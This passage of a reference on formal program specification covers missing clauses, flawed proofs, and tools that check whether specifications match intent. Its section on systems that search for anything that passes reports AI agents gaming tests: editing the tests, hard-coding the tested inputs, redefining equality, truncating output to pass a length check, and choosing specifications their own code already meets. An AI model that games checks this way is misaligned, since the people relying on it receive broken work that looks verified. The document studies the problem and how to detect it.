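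| Code contract | `assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result)` | Every run that actually happens | Some running time, and errors appear only in use |
| Logical contract | For every x, x is in the result exactly when it is in both lists | Every permitted input, before any run | A specialised language, a verifier and a proof |
| Domain-specific language | A description of a file format | Every permitted input, because a tool generates the code | Building the language, which suits only one kind of task |

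Specifications that take less effort to write can be useful without covering everything. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real faults from large Java projects. Daikon, an older tool that infers likely conditions from a program's runs, had missed some of the bugs they caught. One well-chosen condition on a whole data structure, such as "this tree stays in order", can replace hundreds of conditions on separate functions.

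In the last form, the specification generates the code. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere built 3DGen for parsers, the programs that read incoming bytes and divide them into fields. AI agents read an informal description, such as an Internet standard, and write a format description in a small language called 3D. A message that begins with its own length looks like this:

```c
typedef struct _message {
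    UINT16 length;
    UINT8  payload[:byte-size length];
} message;
```

A compiler turns the description into C code and produces a proof that the code accepts only messages that fit the description and never reads outside the message. Parsers are worth this effort. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, let an attacker send a short message with a large number in its length field, and the server replied with whatever lay next to the message in memory. De Moura notes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that the bug survived two years of code review. A parser made from the description above would have rejected the attacker's message.

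3DGen was tested on 20 Internet formats. It restricts its agents to 3D because tools can automatically analyse 3D descriptions, but not C code in general. Because a provably correct parser for the wrong format is useless, the system also generates sample messages to compare its parser with an existing one.

### Missing clauses

Suppose a programmer specifies sorting by requiring that each number in the result be no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and so does one that always returns [1,2,3]. The programmer also has to require that the result contain every number exactly as often as the input does. These two requirements fully specify the result for plain numbers, but if the list is of club members sorted by the year they joined, they leave open the order of members who joined in the same year.

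Experts miss such clauses too. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4 in the verification language Dafny, for a function that returns the elements common to two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". Its first condition requires everything in the result to be in both lists, and its second forbids repeats. Nothing requires an element that is in both lists to appear in the result, so the empty list passes again. Changing the first condition to "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists" closes the gap. A reader who already knows what the function is for can easily supply the missing half without noticing that it is missing.

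In 1969, the computer scientist Peter Naur published a text-formatting problem that shows how much a short English description can leave open. The program receives words separated by blanks or line breaks and must arrange them in new lines. It may break lines only at existing blanks or line breaks, and it must fit as much as possible on each line without exceeding a maximum length. Naur supplied a program and argued that it was correct, but later readers found several errors in it.

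Meyer (1985) examined Naur's description as well as the program, using a list of seven "sins" that specification writers commit. One is silence, which means leaving out some feature of the problem. For example, Naur's description doesn't cover a word longer than the maximum line length, for which no permitted output exists. Ambiguity lets a reader interpret a feature in at least two ways. Overspecification describes part of a possible solution instead of the problem, and noise is text that carries no relevant information. Fixing one fault can introduce others, since a writer who adds sentences to cover a missing feature may also add noise and contradictions.

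Meyer wrote the problem in mathematical notation and then translated the result back into English. *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (Meyer, 2018) recommends this technique for requirements in general. In the new version, the output has a single blank or line break wherever the input has one or more, no line exceeds the maximum length, and there are as few line breaks as possible. If a word is too long, the program reports an error.

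The change from full lines to few line breaks matters. With a maximum of five characters, the text "ab c def" fits on two lines in two ways:

| | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Fill each line in turn | ab c | def |
| Also has one line break | ab | c def |

Meyer's version accepts both. Naur's wording seems to require the first, unless "as much as possible" applies to the lines taken together. The difference might matter to a designer, though a typist may not care. The mathematics doesn't settle which to choose, but it makes the choice hard to overlook. The improved English then lets people who don't read formal notation check that choice. This fits Colyer's (2016) reading of the paper, in *On formalism in specifications*, that formal text supplements a good natural-language description and doesn't replace it.

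A protocol can also be proved secure against a specification that is missing a clause. WPA2, a standard for encrypting Wi-Fi, has a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a key. Researchers had proved that an outsider can't learn the key and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack called KRACK that broke neither guarantee. When a device received the third message, it installed the key and reset a packet counter. If an attacker blocked the device's reply, the access point sent the third message again, and many devices then reinstalled the same key and reset the counter again.

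The cipher uses the key and the counter to produce a stream of bits that hides each packet. After the reset, the device used the same stream for two packets, so an attacker who knew the contents of one could work out the other. The proofs had no clause forbidding a device from using the same counter value twice with one key.

### Properties outside input and output

A specification that relates inputs to outputs can't distinguish two programs that give the same answers. Panchekha, who works on formal specifications of web page layouts, uses the Fibonacci numbers as an example. The first two are 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. A program that follows this definition literally, by calling itself twice for each number, meets the specification, and so does a loop that keeps the last two results. To compute the 51st number, the loop does 49 additions, while the literal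 version makes about 40 billion calls.

Such a specification leaves out running time, memory use, energy use and the timing leaks described in the previous section. Engineers can include these properties only if their model represents them. The turnstile's specification could include a limit of 760 milliseconds because Jackson and Zave's model included durations as well as events. A richer model takes more work to write and makes proofs harder. Users also seldom think to ask for properties they have always had. Someone who orders a faster report generator probably won't mention that it shouldn't use all the memory on a shared machine.

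### False assumptions about the world

A building's owner may require that only authorised people get in. A door controller can't detect who is authorised, so Easterbrook's example specification has it unlock the door when someone enters a valid password. This meets the requirement only if authorised people remember their passwords and keep them to themselves. The same software may work in an office but fail in a care home where residents share passwords because they forget them, since one of the assumptions on the left of the ⊢ is then false.

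In 1960, an American missile warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive attack (discussed in Ladkin, 1996, *Limiting Program Verification*). *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, asks what it would have meant to prove that system correct. Programs work with a model of the world, which includes some things and ignores the rest. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification uses the same model, and no proof relates that model to the world. If the designers' model contained missiles but no moon, a program proved to report every large echo as a missile would have met its specification by reporting the moon as one.

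In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues looked for faults of this kind by reading and testing the code of three systems that spread work over several computers and had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. This counts in favour of proof, because such protocols are hard to get right, and it suggests that testers should concentrate on the parts the proofs don't cover.

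### Goals without a formula, and goals that change

Nobody knows how to write a predicate that is true of attractive web pages and false of ugly ones. Panchekha accepts this but argues that verification is still useful at lower levels. To make a page attractive and usable, a designer decides on two columns, a footer with links on the left, and three toolbars. A tool can check that the page follows these decisions, even though it can't check that the page is attractive and usable. Similarly, nobody can prove that a neutron therapy machine at the University of Washington cures cancer, but researchers there worked on proving that its beam turns on and off when it should.

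In Zave and Jackson's terms, these cases have a specification and a requirement but lack the domain knowledge that would connect them. Nobody can prove that two columns and a footer make an attractive page, so a page verified to have them may still look bad. The designer's judgement has to take the place of the missing knowledge.

Some requirements don't exist until people see the result. Easterbrook observes that users who try a prototype will usually think of new things for it to do, and that most people didn't know they wanted a camera in their phone until they saw one. Developers who respond by freezing the requirements early may deliver something useless, while those who write nothing down may never settle on a product. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, acknowledges the complaint that customers don't know what they want and keep changing their minds,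 but thinks this calls for more careful study of requirements and firm procedures for change. Easterbrook treats the written problem as a record of current understanding, which developers revise as they build. His approach seems better when changes take little work, though a proof adds work to every change.

### The dispute over program verification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) thought that proving programs correct was a hopeless project. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, retold it, generalised it and used it elsewhere, not because someone has written a long formal deduction. In one of their examples, American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's mistake. They argued that proofs about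 programs are so long and dull that nobody will read them, so these proofs can't earn trust in the way mathematical proofs do.

They also doubted that anyone could write the specifications. A classic algorithm has a short specification that stays the same for decades, but the specification of a real system can be about as long as the system itself and change daily. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They thought a fully automatic verifier was out of the question, and that even if one existed, it would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program.

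That prediction was wrong. Engineers have since verified an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and cryptographic software. People don't need to read these proofs, because a small program checks every step. For a long time, though, the work involved kept proof out of ordinary projects. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a person-day for each line of C. For most systems, bugs cost less than that much work, especially since users bear much of the cost. Kleppmann expects AI to change this, because the checker will reject any nonsense a model invents. The 20-minute Lean proofs in the first section of this reference suggest that the change has begun.

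Hoare's 1996 paper raises a different doubt about the need for proof. He had expected unreliability to limit the size of programs, yet telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code. Of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, only about ten came from software errors. Hoare credited this reliability to design reviews, testing, years of debugging and deliberate over-engineering, and gave proof only a small direct role. But he thought the ideas behind proof, such as preconditions and assertions, had improved how engineers designed and reviewed programs. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes, says that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements."

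Two objections in principle remain. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can establish facts about an abstract program, but only observation can show how the physical machine running it behaves. He is right, but Hoare had already treated the hardware's behaviour as an assumption in 1969, much as Jackson and Zave later did with the damper, and the proof then shows which assumptions to test.

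The other objection is that the step from informal wishes to a formal statement must itself be informal. De Millo and colleagues raised it before Perlis put it in an epigram. Making proof easier doesn't remove that step. Kleppmann says the challenge will move to defining the specification, and de Moura adds that for a voting system or a medical device, there is also the question of who decides what "correct" means. But this is hardly a reason to prefer tests and code review to proof, because they depend on the same informal step, and a specification at least lets people inspect the result.

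A specification is easiest to inspect when it is much shorter than the code. The two clauses that specify sorting take two lines, while a fast sorting routine may take hundreds. De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and using it as the specification for a fast one. This works for compression and sorting, but less well for the French railway's payroll, because even the simplest correct program has to include 3,000 rates.

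A short partial specification can also be useful when a complete one isn't feasible. Memory safety requires that a program never touch memory it shouldn't. This requirement applies equally to a payroll system, a web browser and a game, because it doesn't depend on what the program is for. A memory-safe payroll system can still calculate pay incorrectly, but memory safety rules out Heartbleed and many other serious security holes.

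### When a system searches for anything that passes

A programmer who receives the weak specification for sorting will still write a function that sorts, because the programmer knows what sorting is for and fills in the missing clause without thinking. A system that tries programs until one passes lacks this safeguard unless its training happens to supply it. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the stated objective or tests in a way that defeats their purpose.

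The harder a task is, the more likely it is that a program that passes the tests is one the user would reject. Suppose a system generates candidate programs at random and submits the first that passes. Let p be the share of candidates that pass and that the user would accept, and q the share that pass but that the user would reject. The chance that the user would reject the submitted program is q / (p + q). If p is 30% and q is 1%, that chance is about 3%. If the task is harder and p falls to 1% while q stays the same, it is 50%. If the task is impossible, the user would reject every program that passes. Training can increase q, because rewarding a model for passing tests reinforces whatever passed, including shortcuts.

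People under pressure game tests too. Hoare advised managers to design many more tests than they would have time to run and choose among them at random at the last minute, so that programmers couldn't adapt the program to the tests. An AI system can make far more attempts than a programmer. De Moura describes a C compiler that parallel AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines and can compile Linux, but it also contains hard-coded values to satisfy the test suite.

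De Moura proposes proof as the remedy because it covers all inputs and so "cannot be gamed", but the specification still can be. An agent could write code that returns the empty list and correctly prove that it meets the "strong" Dafny specification for common elements. If the agent also writes the specification, it can choose one that its code already meets. De Millo and colleagues gave a similar warning in 1979, that a proof has value only if people derive the program and the specification independently.

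*ImpossibleBench*, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in 2025, deliberately sets p to zero. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and changes the tests to contradict the written descriptions. An agent that follows the description must fail, so every pass is a case of gaming. On one version of the harder tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or redefined when two values count as equal. The rate depended strongly on the wording of the instructions. Because it comes from 2025 models in a situation built to tempt them, it doesn't show how often agents do this in ordinary work.

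Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, studied solutions that had already passed the official tests for ordinary benchmark tasks. For each solution, an AI agent splits the task description into separate requirements, looks for any that the solution may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. A test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the solution being examined fails it. A second agent, which judges by the task description alone, rejects tests that demand something the description doesn't ask for.

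One task required a compressed snapshot to be smaller than a baseline. When the compressed data was too big, the submitted code truncated it to one byte less than the baseline. The result was no longer a valid compressed file, but the official test compared only the lengths. Other failures look like oversights. In a task about assigning to parts of a list, one solution copied elements one at a time into the list it was still reading from. When [1,2,3] is replaced with its own reverse, such code produces [1,2,1]. The official tests missed this because they never assigned a list to itself.

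| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed official tests | Passed but violated the task | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% |
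| All | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The solutions came from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. About a third of the solutions that passed their tests violated their task, but that figure includes honest mistakes and forgotten cases as well as gaming. It also depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the violations. DeepSWE's tests were written by hand to avoid weak ones, so its high rate suggests that careful test writing alone is not enough to catch violations on long tasks.

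Test writers also find it hard to foresee where solutions will go wrong. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues tried an existing method that strengthens the tests before anyone has seen a solution. It caught 9.9% of the violations the full audit found. A reduced version of their method, which audits a few solutions to each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others, caught 72.4%, but the full audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to task descriptions that left it unclear whether a behavior was required.

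## Checking that a specification says what was meant

Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right. But users have limited time, and many can't read formal notation, so researchers have built automatic checks. Each check uses a stand-in for the user's judgement, such as a set of examples, a second specification, or a model's interpretation of the request. The stand-in can be incomplete or wrong, and this makes the check's results wrong in the same way.

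### Scoring a specification against examples

Soundness and completeness, as defined at the start of this reference, refer to everything the user would accept, which nobody can list. Lahiri's measures instead use test cases, each with an input and a correct output. A specification is sound on the tests if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, a tool alters the correct outputs and calculates the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. Both measures can be used before anyone writes the code that the specification describes.

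Take "remove duplicates" again, and suppose the user wants every repeated number to vanish. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], the correct output is [1,3,4]. Suppose the tool produces four altered outputs: [1,2,3,4], [], [1,3] and [1,1,3,4]. One candidate specification requires only that the result contain no repeats:

```python
len(result) == len(set(result))
```

Another is Lahiri's two-line postcondition from the first section, which requires the result to contain every number that occurs once in the input and no other numbers.

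| Output | No repeats | Lahiri's two lines | All three lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] (correct) | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| [1,2,3,4] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| [] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| [1,3] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| [1,1,3,4] | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Completeness | 1/4 = 25% | 3/4 = 75% | 4/4 = 100% |

All three specifications are sound on this test. A condition requiring the result to have as many elements as the input has distinct numbers would be unsound, because the input has four distinct numbers and the condition would reject [1,3,4].

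A specification can score 100% and still be incomplete. The three lines together still accept [4,3,1], which was not among the altered outputs. If the tool adds it, the score drops to 80%. Accepting [4,3,1] is a real fault only if the user cares about order. A poor choice of alterations can also make the score too high. If all four altered outputs had contained a repeated number, "no repeats" alone would have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants the alterations to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

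Even with these limits, the measures find errors that experts miss. They revealed the missing half of the "strong" Dafny specification described in the previous section. Across the whole evaluation, they found three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

### Running specifications on tests and "hacks"

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, applied the same idea to 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They asked AI agents to write a precondition and a postcondition for each problem in Verus, a verification system for the language Rust. Verus conditions are logical statements that don't normally run, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that turns them into ordinary functions that return true or false. For each test, their evaluator first tries to prove whether the conditions hold,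 and runs the function if that fails.

They illustrate the possible mistakes with the simple task of finding the first position of a number k in a sorted array, counting from zero, or returning −1 if k is absent.

| Faulty specification | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid array [10,20,20,20,30] |
| The precondition checks only the length of the array | It accepts the unsorted array [3,2,3] |
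| The postcondition never allows −1 | It rejects the correct answer when k is absent |
| The postcondition allows any position that holds k | It accepts position 3 for k = 20, which first appears at position 1 |

Strictness has opposite effects in the two conditions. A postcondition that is too strict makes correct programs fail. A precondition that is too strict excuses the program from inputs it ought to handle, so the verifier may approve a bad program. If the precondition is too loose, a correct binary search may fail verification because it relies on the array being sorted. (Agarwal and colleagues, like several others cited below, use "sound" and "complete" the other way round from this reference.)

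Ordinary test suites contain plenty of valid inputs and correct outputs, but few invalid inputs or wrong outputs. Codeforces collects both through "hacks", which are inputs that competitors submit to break other competitors' solutions after those solutions have passed the official tests. If the site rejects a hack as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the hack is valid and the solution answers it wrongly, the postcondition should reject that answer. The average problem has 21 invalid inputs and 55 wrong outputs, along with about 80 valid inputs and 78 correct outputs.

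Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 21.5% and 25.5% for three open-weight models. Each model was limited to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs, so nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted everything they should have but also accepted an invalid input or an incorrect output.

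GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly. The researchers examined 187 problems, each with a single right answer per input, for which the model had written a faulty specification. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them.

Asking a model whether a specification is right takes much less preparation than collecting tests. But when GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that the tests had shown to be faulty. A different model might judge them more strictly. The tests surely miss some faults too, and this comparison doesn't include those.

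Running a specification also avoids a difficulty of relying on proof. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant, on the HumanEval exercises. A model had to prove that each specification accepts the correct outputs. It then tried to prove that the specification accepts wrong ones, and any success counted against the specification. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced specifications that passed for 28% of the exercises, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, for 1.2%.

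A failed proof can mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover isn't good enough, so these low scores don't necessarily mean that the specifications are bad. Experts wrote a specification for each exercise by hand, and the best prover could show that these accepted all the correct outputs in only 30% of cases. A score of 28% is therefore close to the highest the experts' specifications could have received.

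### Searching for a second answer

Property-based testing runs a check on many random values to find one that fails. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) use it to test specifications written in Lean. For each test case, their tool checks that the specification accepts the input and the intended output. It then searches for other outputs that the specification accepts by trying random values and small changes to the intended output, such as flipping true to false, shifting a number, or inserting and deleting list elements.

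In one example, a program must decide whether an array is a rotation of a sorted array, as [3,4,1,2] is. A draft postcondition reads "if the result is true, the array is sorted and rotated". For [1,2,3] the intended result is true. The tool tries false instead, and the postcondition still holds, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A program that always returns false would therefore meet this specification. Changing the postcondition to "the result is true if and only if the array is sorted and rotated" fixes the problem.

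The researchers used the method while generating specifications for 188 problems from VERINA, a benchmark for verified programming in Lean. By their count, seven specifications that departed from the intended meaning passed a review by a model. Property-based testing caught two of these, leaving five in the final set. Three of the five were plainly wrong, and each imposed a condition that nobody had asked for. The tests couldn't reveal the extra condition because all the test cases happened to satisfy it.

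The other two added rules of their own, such as how to break a tie, so that each input would have only one right answer. The search also treats each input as having only one right answer, so in the duplicates example it would report [4,3,1] as a fault even if the user didn't care about order. A programmer who tightened the specification after every such report would make it too strict.

Some tools check, without test cases, whether a specification allows more than one result for the same input. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a check that calls a function twice with the same input and has the verifier try to prove, from the specification alone, that the two results are equal. If the proof succeeds, the specification allows only one result. If it fails, the specification may be weak, or the proof may just be too hard. *DafnyCert* (2026) requires stronger evidence. It calls a specification weak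 only if it has two programs that both pass verification but give different outputs for the same valid input. A user can then compare the outputs and decide whether the difference matters.

A specification can allow exactly one answer for each input, and that answer can still be wrong. For example, requiring the result to equal `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` gives [1,2,3,4] to the user who wanted [1,3,4].

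### Translating the specification back into English

Reviewers who already know the request can overlook gaps like the one in the "strong" Dafny specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prevent this by dividing the work between two models. The first sees only the formal specification and describes it in plain English. The second compares that description with the user's request without seeing the formal specification.

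In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the rest. The method's name, `remove_front`, matches the request, but its specification requires the new array to equal the slice `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which omits the last element instead of the first. The first model describes the new array as containing all the elements except the last, and the second flags the mismatch with the request.

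The researchers tested the method on 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal statement in Dafny, Lean, Rocq or the proof assistant Isabelle. They took unfaithful pairs from an existing benchmark or made them by altering correct statements. A judge could do well just by spotting signs of editing, so they also rewrote 1,029 correct statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation. A good judge must accept these.

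The score averages the share of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful pairs that it disputes, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50. The "guided" single call in the table gives one model both texts and the list of harmless rewrites and typical mismatches that claimcheck's own judge receives.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
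| Guided single call | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. Claimcheck beat the guided call by 4.2 to 6.0 points, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. On Lean, however, it caught only 88.4% of the unfaithful statements, compared with 95.9% for the guided call, so someone mainly worried about approving a bad specification might prefer the guided call there.

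Hiding the request from the first model does help. When the model could see the request, the share of unfaithful pairs that the method caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, as one would expect if the model then described what the specification should require rather than what it does require.

The benefit shrinks with better judges. The researchers tested other models in a variant of the method that also gives the judge the formal statement. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 19 to 25 points higher than with its plain single call, but Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, scored within a point of its guided call.

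Amster and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an earlier comparison, which used Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. Translating the statements back into English scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, while judging them directly scored 0.85. Those statements contain natural errors, so they are closer to what a user would have to check than the deliberately altered statements in the new benchmark. Many of the benchmark's alterations are also crude, because most of the unfaithful statements in Isabelle and Rocq are negations of the correct ones.

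### Comparing independent specifications

A model can also write several specifications for the same request, and a tool can check whether they agree. The simplest method is to choose the most common meaning, but models often repeat the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the task of finding the last position in a list whose number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. The model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote a correct specification in five of 30 attempts. Eight attempts shared a mistake that allowed −1 as an answer for every list, so the most common meaning would be wrong.

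One way to check a specification is to have a model express the request in two different ways. A tool takes apart the model's first attempts and builds two small formal languages from the pieces, so that the same specification has a different structure in each. The model then writes new specifications in both languages. The tool accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to a specification in the other language.

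This makes shared mistakes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. On HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval, two wrong specifications agreed 21.9% of the time, down from 25.2% when the model wrote both in an ordinary formal language. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

With GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, half of the specifications that the method accepted were correct, compared with just over a quarter of those that voting accepted. But the method accepts very few specifications. Averaged over the models tested, it accepted one for 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting accepted one for 48.8%. Most of voting's extra acceptances must have been wrong, though, because the first attempts included a correct specification for only 13% of the tasks.

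Disagreement between specifications can also reveal a case that the description leaves out. One HumanEval task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The description doesn't cover the case where the word to look for is empty. In one of the two languages, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false" in that case, and in the other all ten required "true". More samples wouldn't settle which answer is right, but the user can now be asked what the program should return when that word is empty.

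### Errors in the reference specifications

Some benchmarks grade a model's specification by comparing it with a reference that experts wrote, but the reference can also be wrong. Feng and colleagues found faults in 16 of the 189 reference specifications in VERINA and 18 of the 161 in CLEVER, both Lean benchmarks. Most of the faulty references accepted wrong outputs. Property-based testing found 13 of the VERINA faults in nine minutes on a laptop, whereas proving equivalence with an AI prover took about eight hours. Of the 16 VERINA faults, 15 have since been dealt with.

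Larger and more practical collections have the same problem. Amster and colleagues report that roughly one in ten specifications in a benchmark for "vericoding", the generation of verified programs, was too weak, and another one in six translated the task badly. The benchmark's creators found these flaws by reading the specifications by hand. *DafnyCert* reports that an earlier tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

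Agreement with a reference specification is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, lists 81 benchmark entries with flawed references. AI agents occasionally proved their own specification equivalent to a flawed reference. Each time, the two specifications shared a bug or a faulty helper function, or both were impossible to satisfy for some input.

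Test suites also contain mistakes. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes an exercise about arrays of non-negative integers to which someone had added a test containing a negative integer. A program that failed only on negative numbers was marked as faulty, although it satisfied the description.

Benchmark designers can let the systems under test challenge the benchmark's specifications and reference programs. In *Vero* (2026), an agent may submit a machine-checked proof that no program can meet a specification, that several specifications contradict each other, or that the reference program fails its own specification. Such a proof is much better evidence than a model's unproven claim of an error. But it can't expose a specification that is too weak, because weak specifications are easy to meet.

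### What a successful proof is worth

A program can pass verification because its specification requires almost nothing. Any program meets the postcondition "true", and *VerusEval* (2026) points out that any program also meets a specification whose precondition is never true, because it covers no inputs. Less extreme gaps are harder to notice. For example, one generated specification required a function to return a list of the minimum length, but didn't require it to be one of the input lists.

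*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) examined what a verifier had actually proved about programs from one published method. In that method, a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. The researchers ran the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, making ten attempts at each of the 164 exercises. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%).

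Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that these programs would stop and would avoid errors such as reading outside an array, but it had proved nothing general about their answers. Only 1.9% of accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification, compared with 2.7% and 2.3% on two harder benchmarks. Postconditions were probably rare because the example in the method's prompt has none and only lists expected outputs to check when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the method for this, but they object to summarizing its results in a single verification rate.

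The 1.9% figure can miss meaningful specifications and include empty ones. A postcondition such as `r == 2 * x`, written directly in the program, refers to no separate definition but may be exactly what the user wants. Another postcondition can refer to a definition that accepts everything. Vempaty and colleagues state that a missing reference doesn't prove a specification empty. The 94.7% is firmer evidence, since a program without a postcondition can't have a proof that its answers are right.

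Most of the programs worked anyway. Of all the attempts, 92.6% passed the standard tests and 77.4% passed a more thorough set. As a measure of correctness, though, 99.1% would be considerably too high.

The researchers' own system requires every component of a program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may have caused these failures, but so could errors in the translation into Rust or in the tests.

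A further check on the second set examined the specifications themselves. Of the 1,316 programs that had been verified and had passed their tests, only 535 (41%) also had a specification that passed checks of its precondition and tests with correct and wrong outputs. So even when a program is correct, its specification may not be good enough to rule out an incorrect program. All these results come from a single model, and another model or a different prompt might do better.

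### Specifications that copy the bug

A missing postcondition is easy to spot, but one that a model has derived from faulty code is harder to notice. Suppose the user wants [1,3,4], but the program is `keep_one_copy`, which returns [1,2,3,4]. A model that reads the program might write "the result contains every number in the input exactly once". The program passes verification because it meets this specification, but the specification now requires the bug and would reject the right answer. A weak specification such as "no repeats" would also let the program pass, but it would accept the right answer too.

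*Neuro-Formal Verification* describes a real case in which a faulty program returned the largest number in a list plus one. Its specification correctly required the result to equal Python's `max`. The verification system needed a formal definition of `max` for the proof, and it made one by copying the faulty program's loop. This definition also added one, so the proof succeeded. In another case, the system generated a precondition that excluded exactly the inputs on which the program failed.

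Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often models make such mistakes. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with thinking modes off, received each program and its problem description, but weren't told whether the program was correct. The models wrote specifications in ACSL, a language for annotating C, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that each program met its specification. If a program is wrong, a faithful specification should make the proof fail.

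| Model | Wrong programs given a faithful specification | Correct programs verified | Wrong programs verified | Wrong approvals due to a copied bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 25.2% | 3.7% | 27 of 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.6% | 14.6% | 9.2% | 48 of 83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.3% | 15.6% | 7.6% | 36 of 69 |

Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a faithful specification. Most of the other specifications did not lead the verifier to approve a wrong program, because they had syntax errors or made the proof fail for some unrelated reason. When the verifier did approve a wrong program, it was usually because the specification repeated the program's bug rather than because it was too weak.

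The table also shows how much a successful proof should raise someone's confidence. Let c be the share of programs that are correct, a the share of correct programs that pass verification, and b the share of wrong programs that pass. The chance that a verified program is correct is

ca / (ca + (1 − c)b).

If half of the programs are correct, a program that satisfies its specification has an 87% chance of being correct with GPT-5.5's specifications and a 61% chance with GPT-5.4-mini's. If only one program in ten is correct, the chance falls to 43% even with GPT-5.5's specifications. Complete specifications would reject every incorrect program, so the chance would be 100%.

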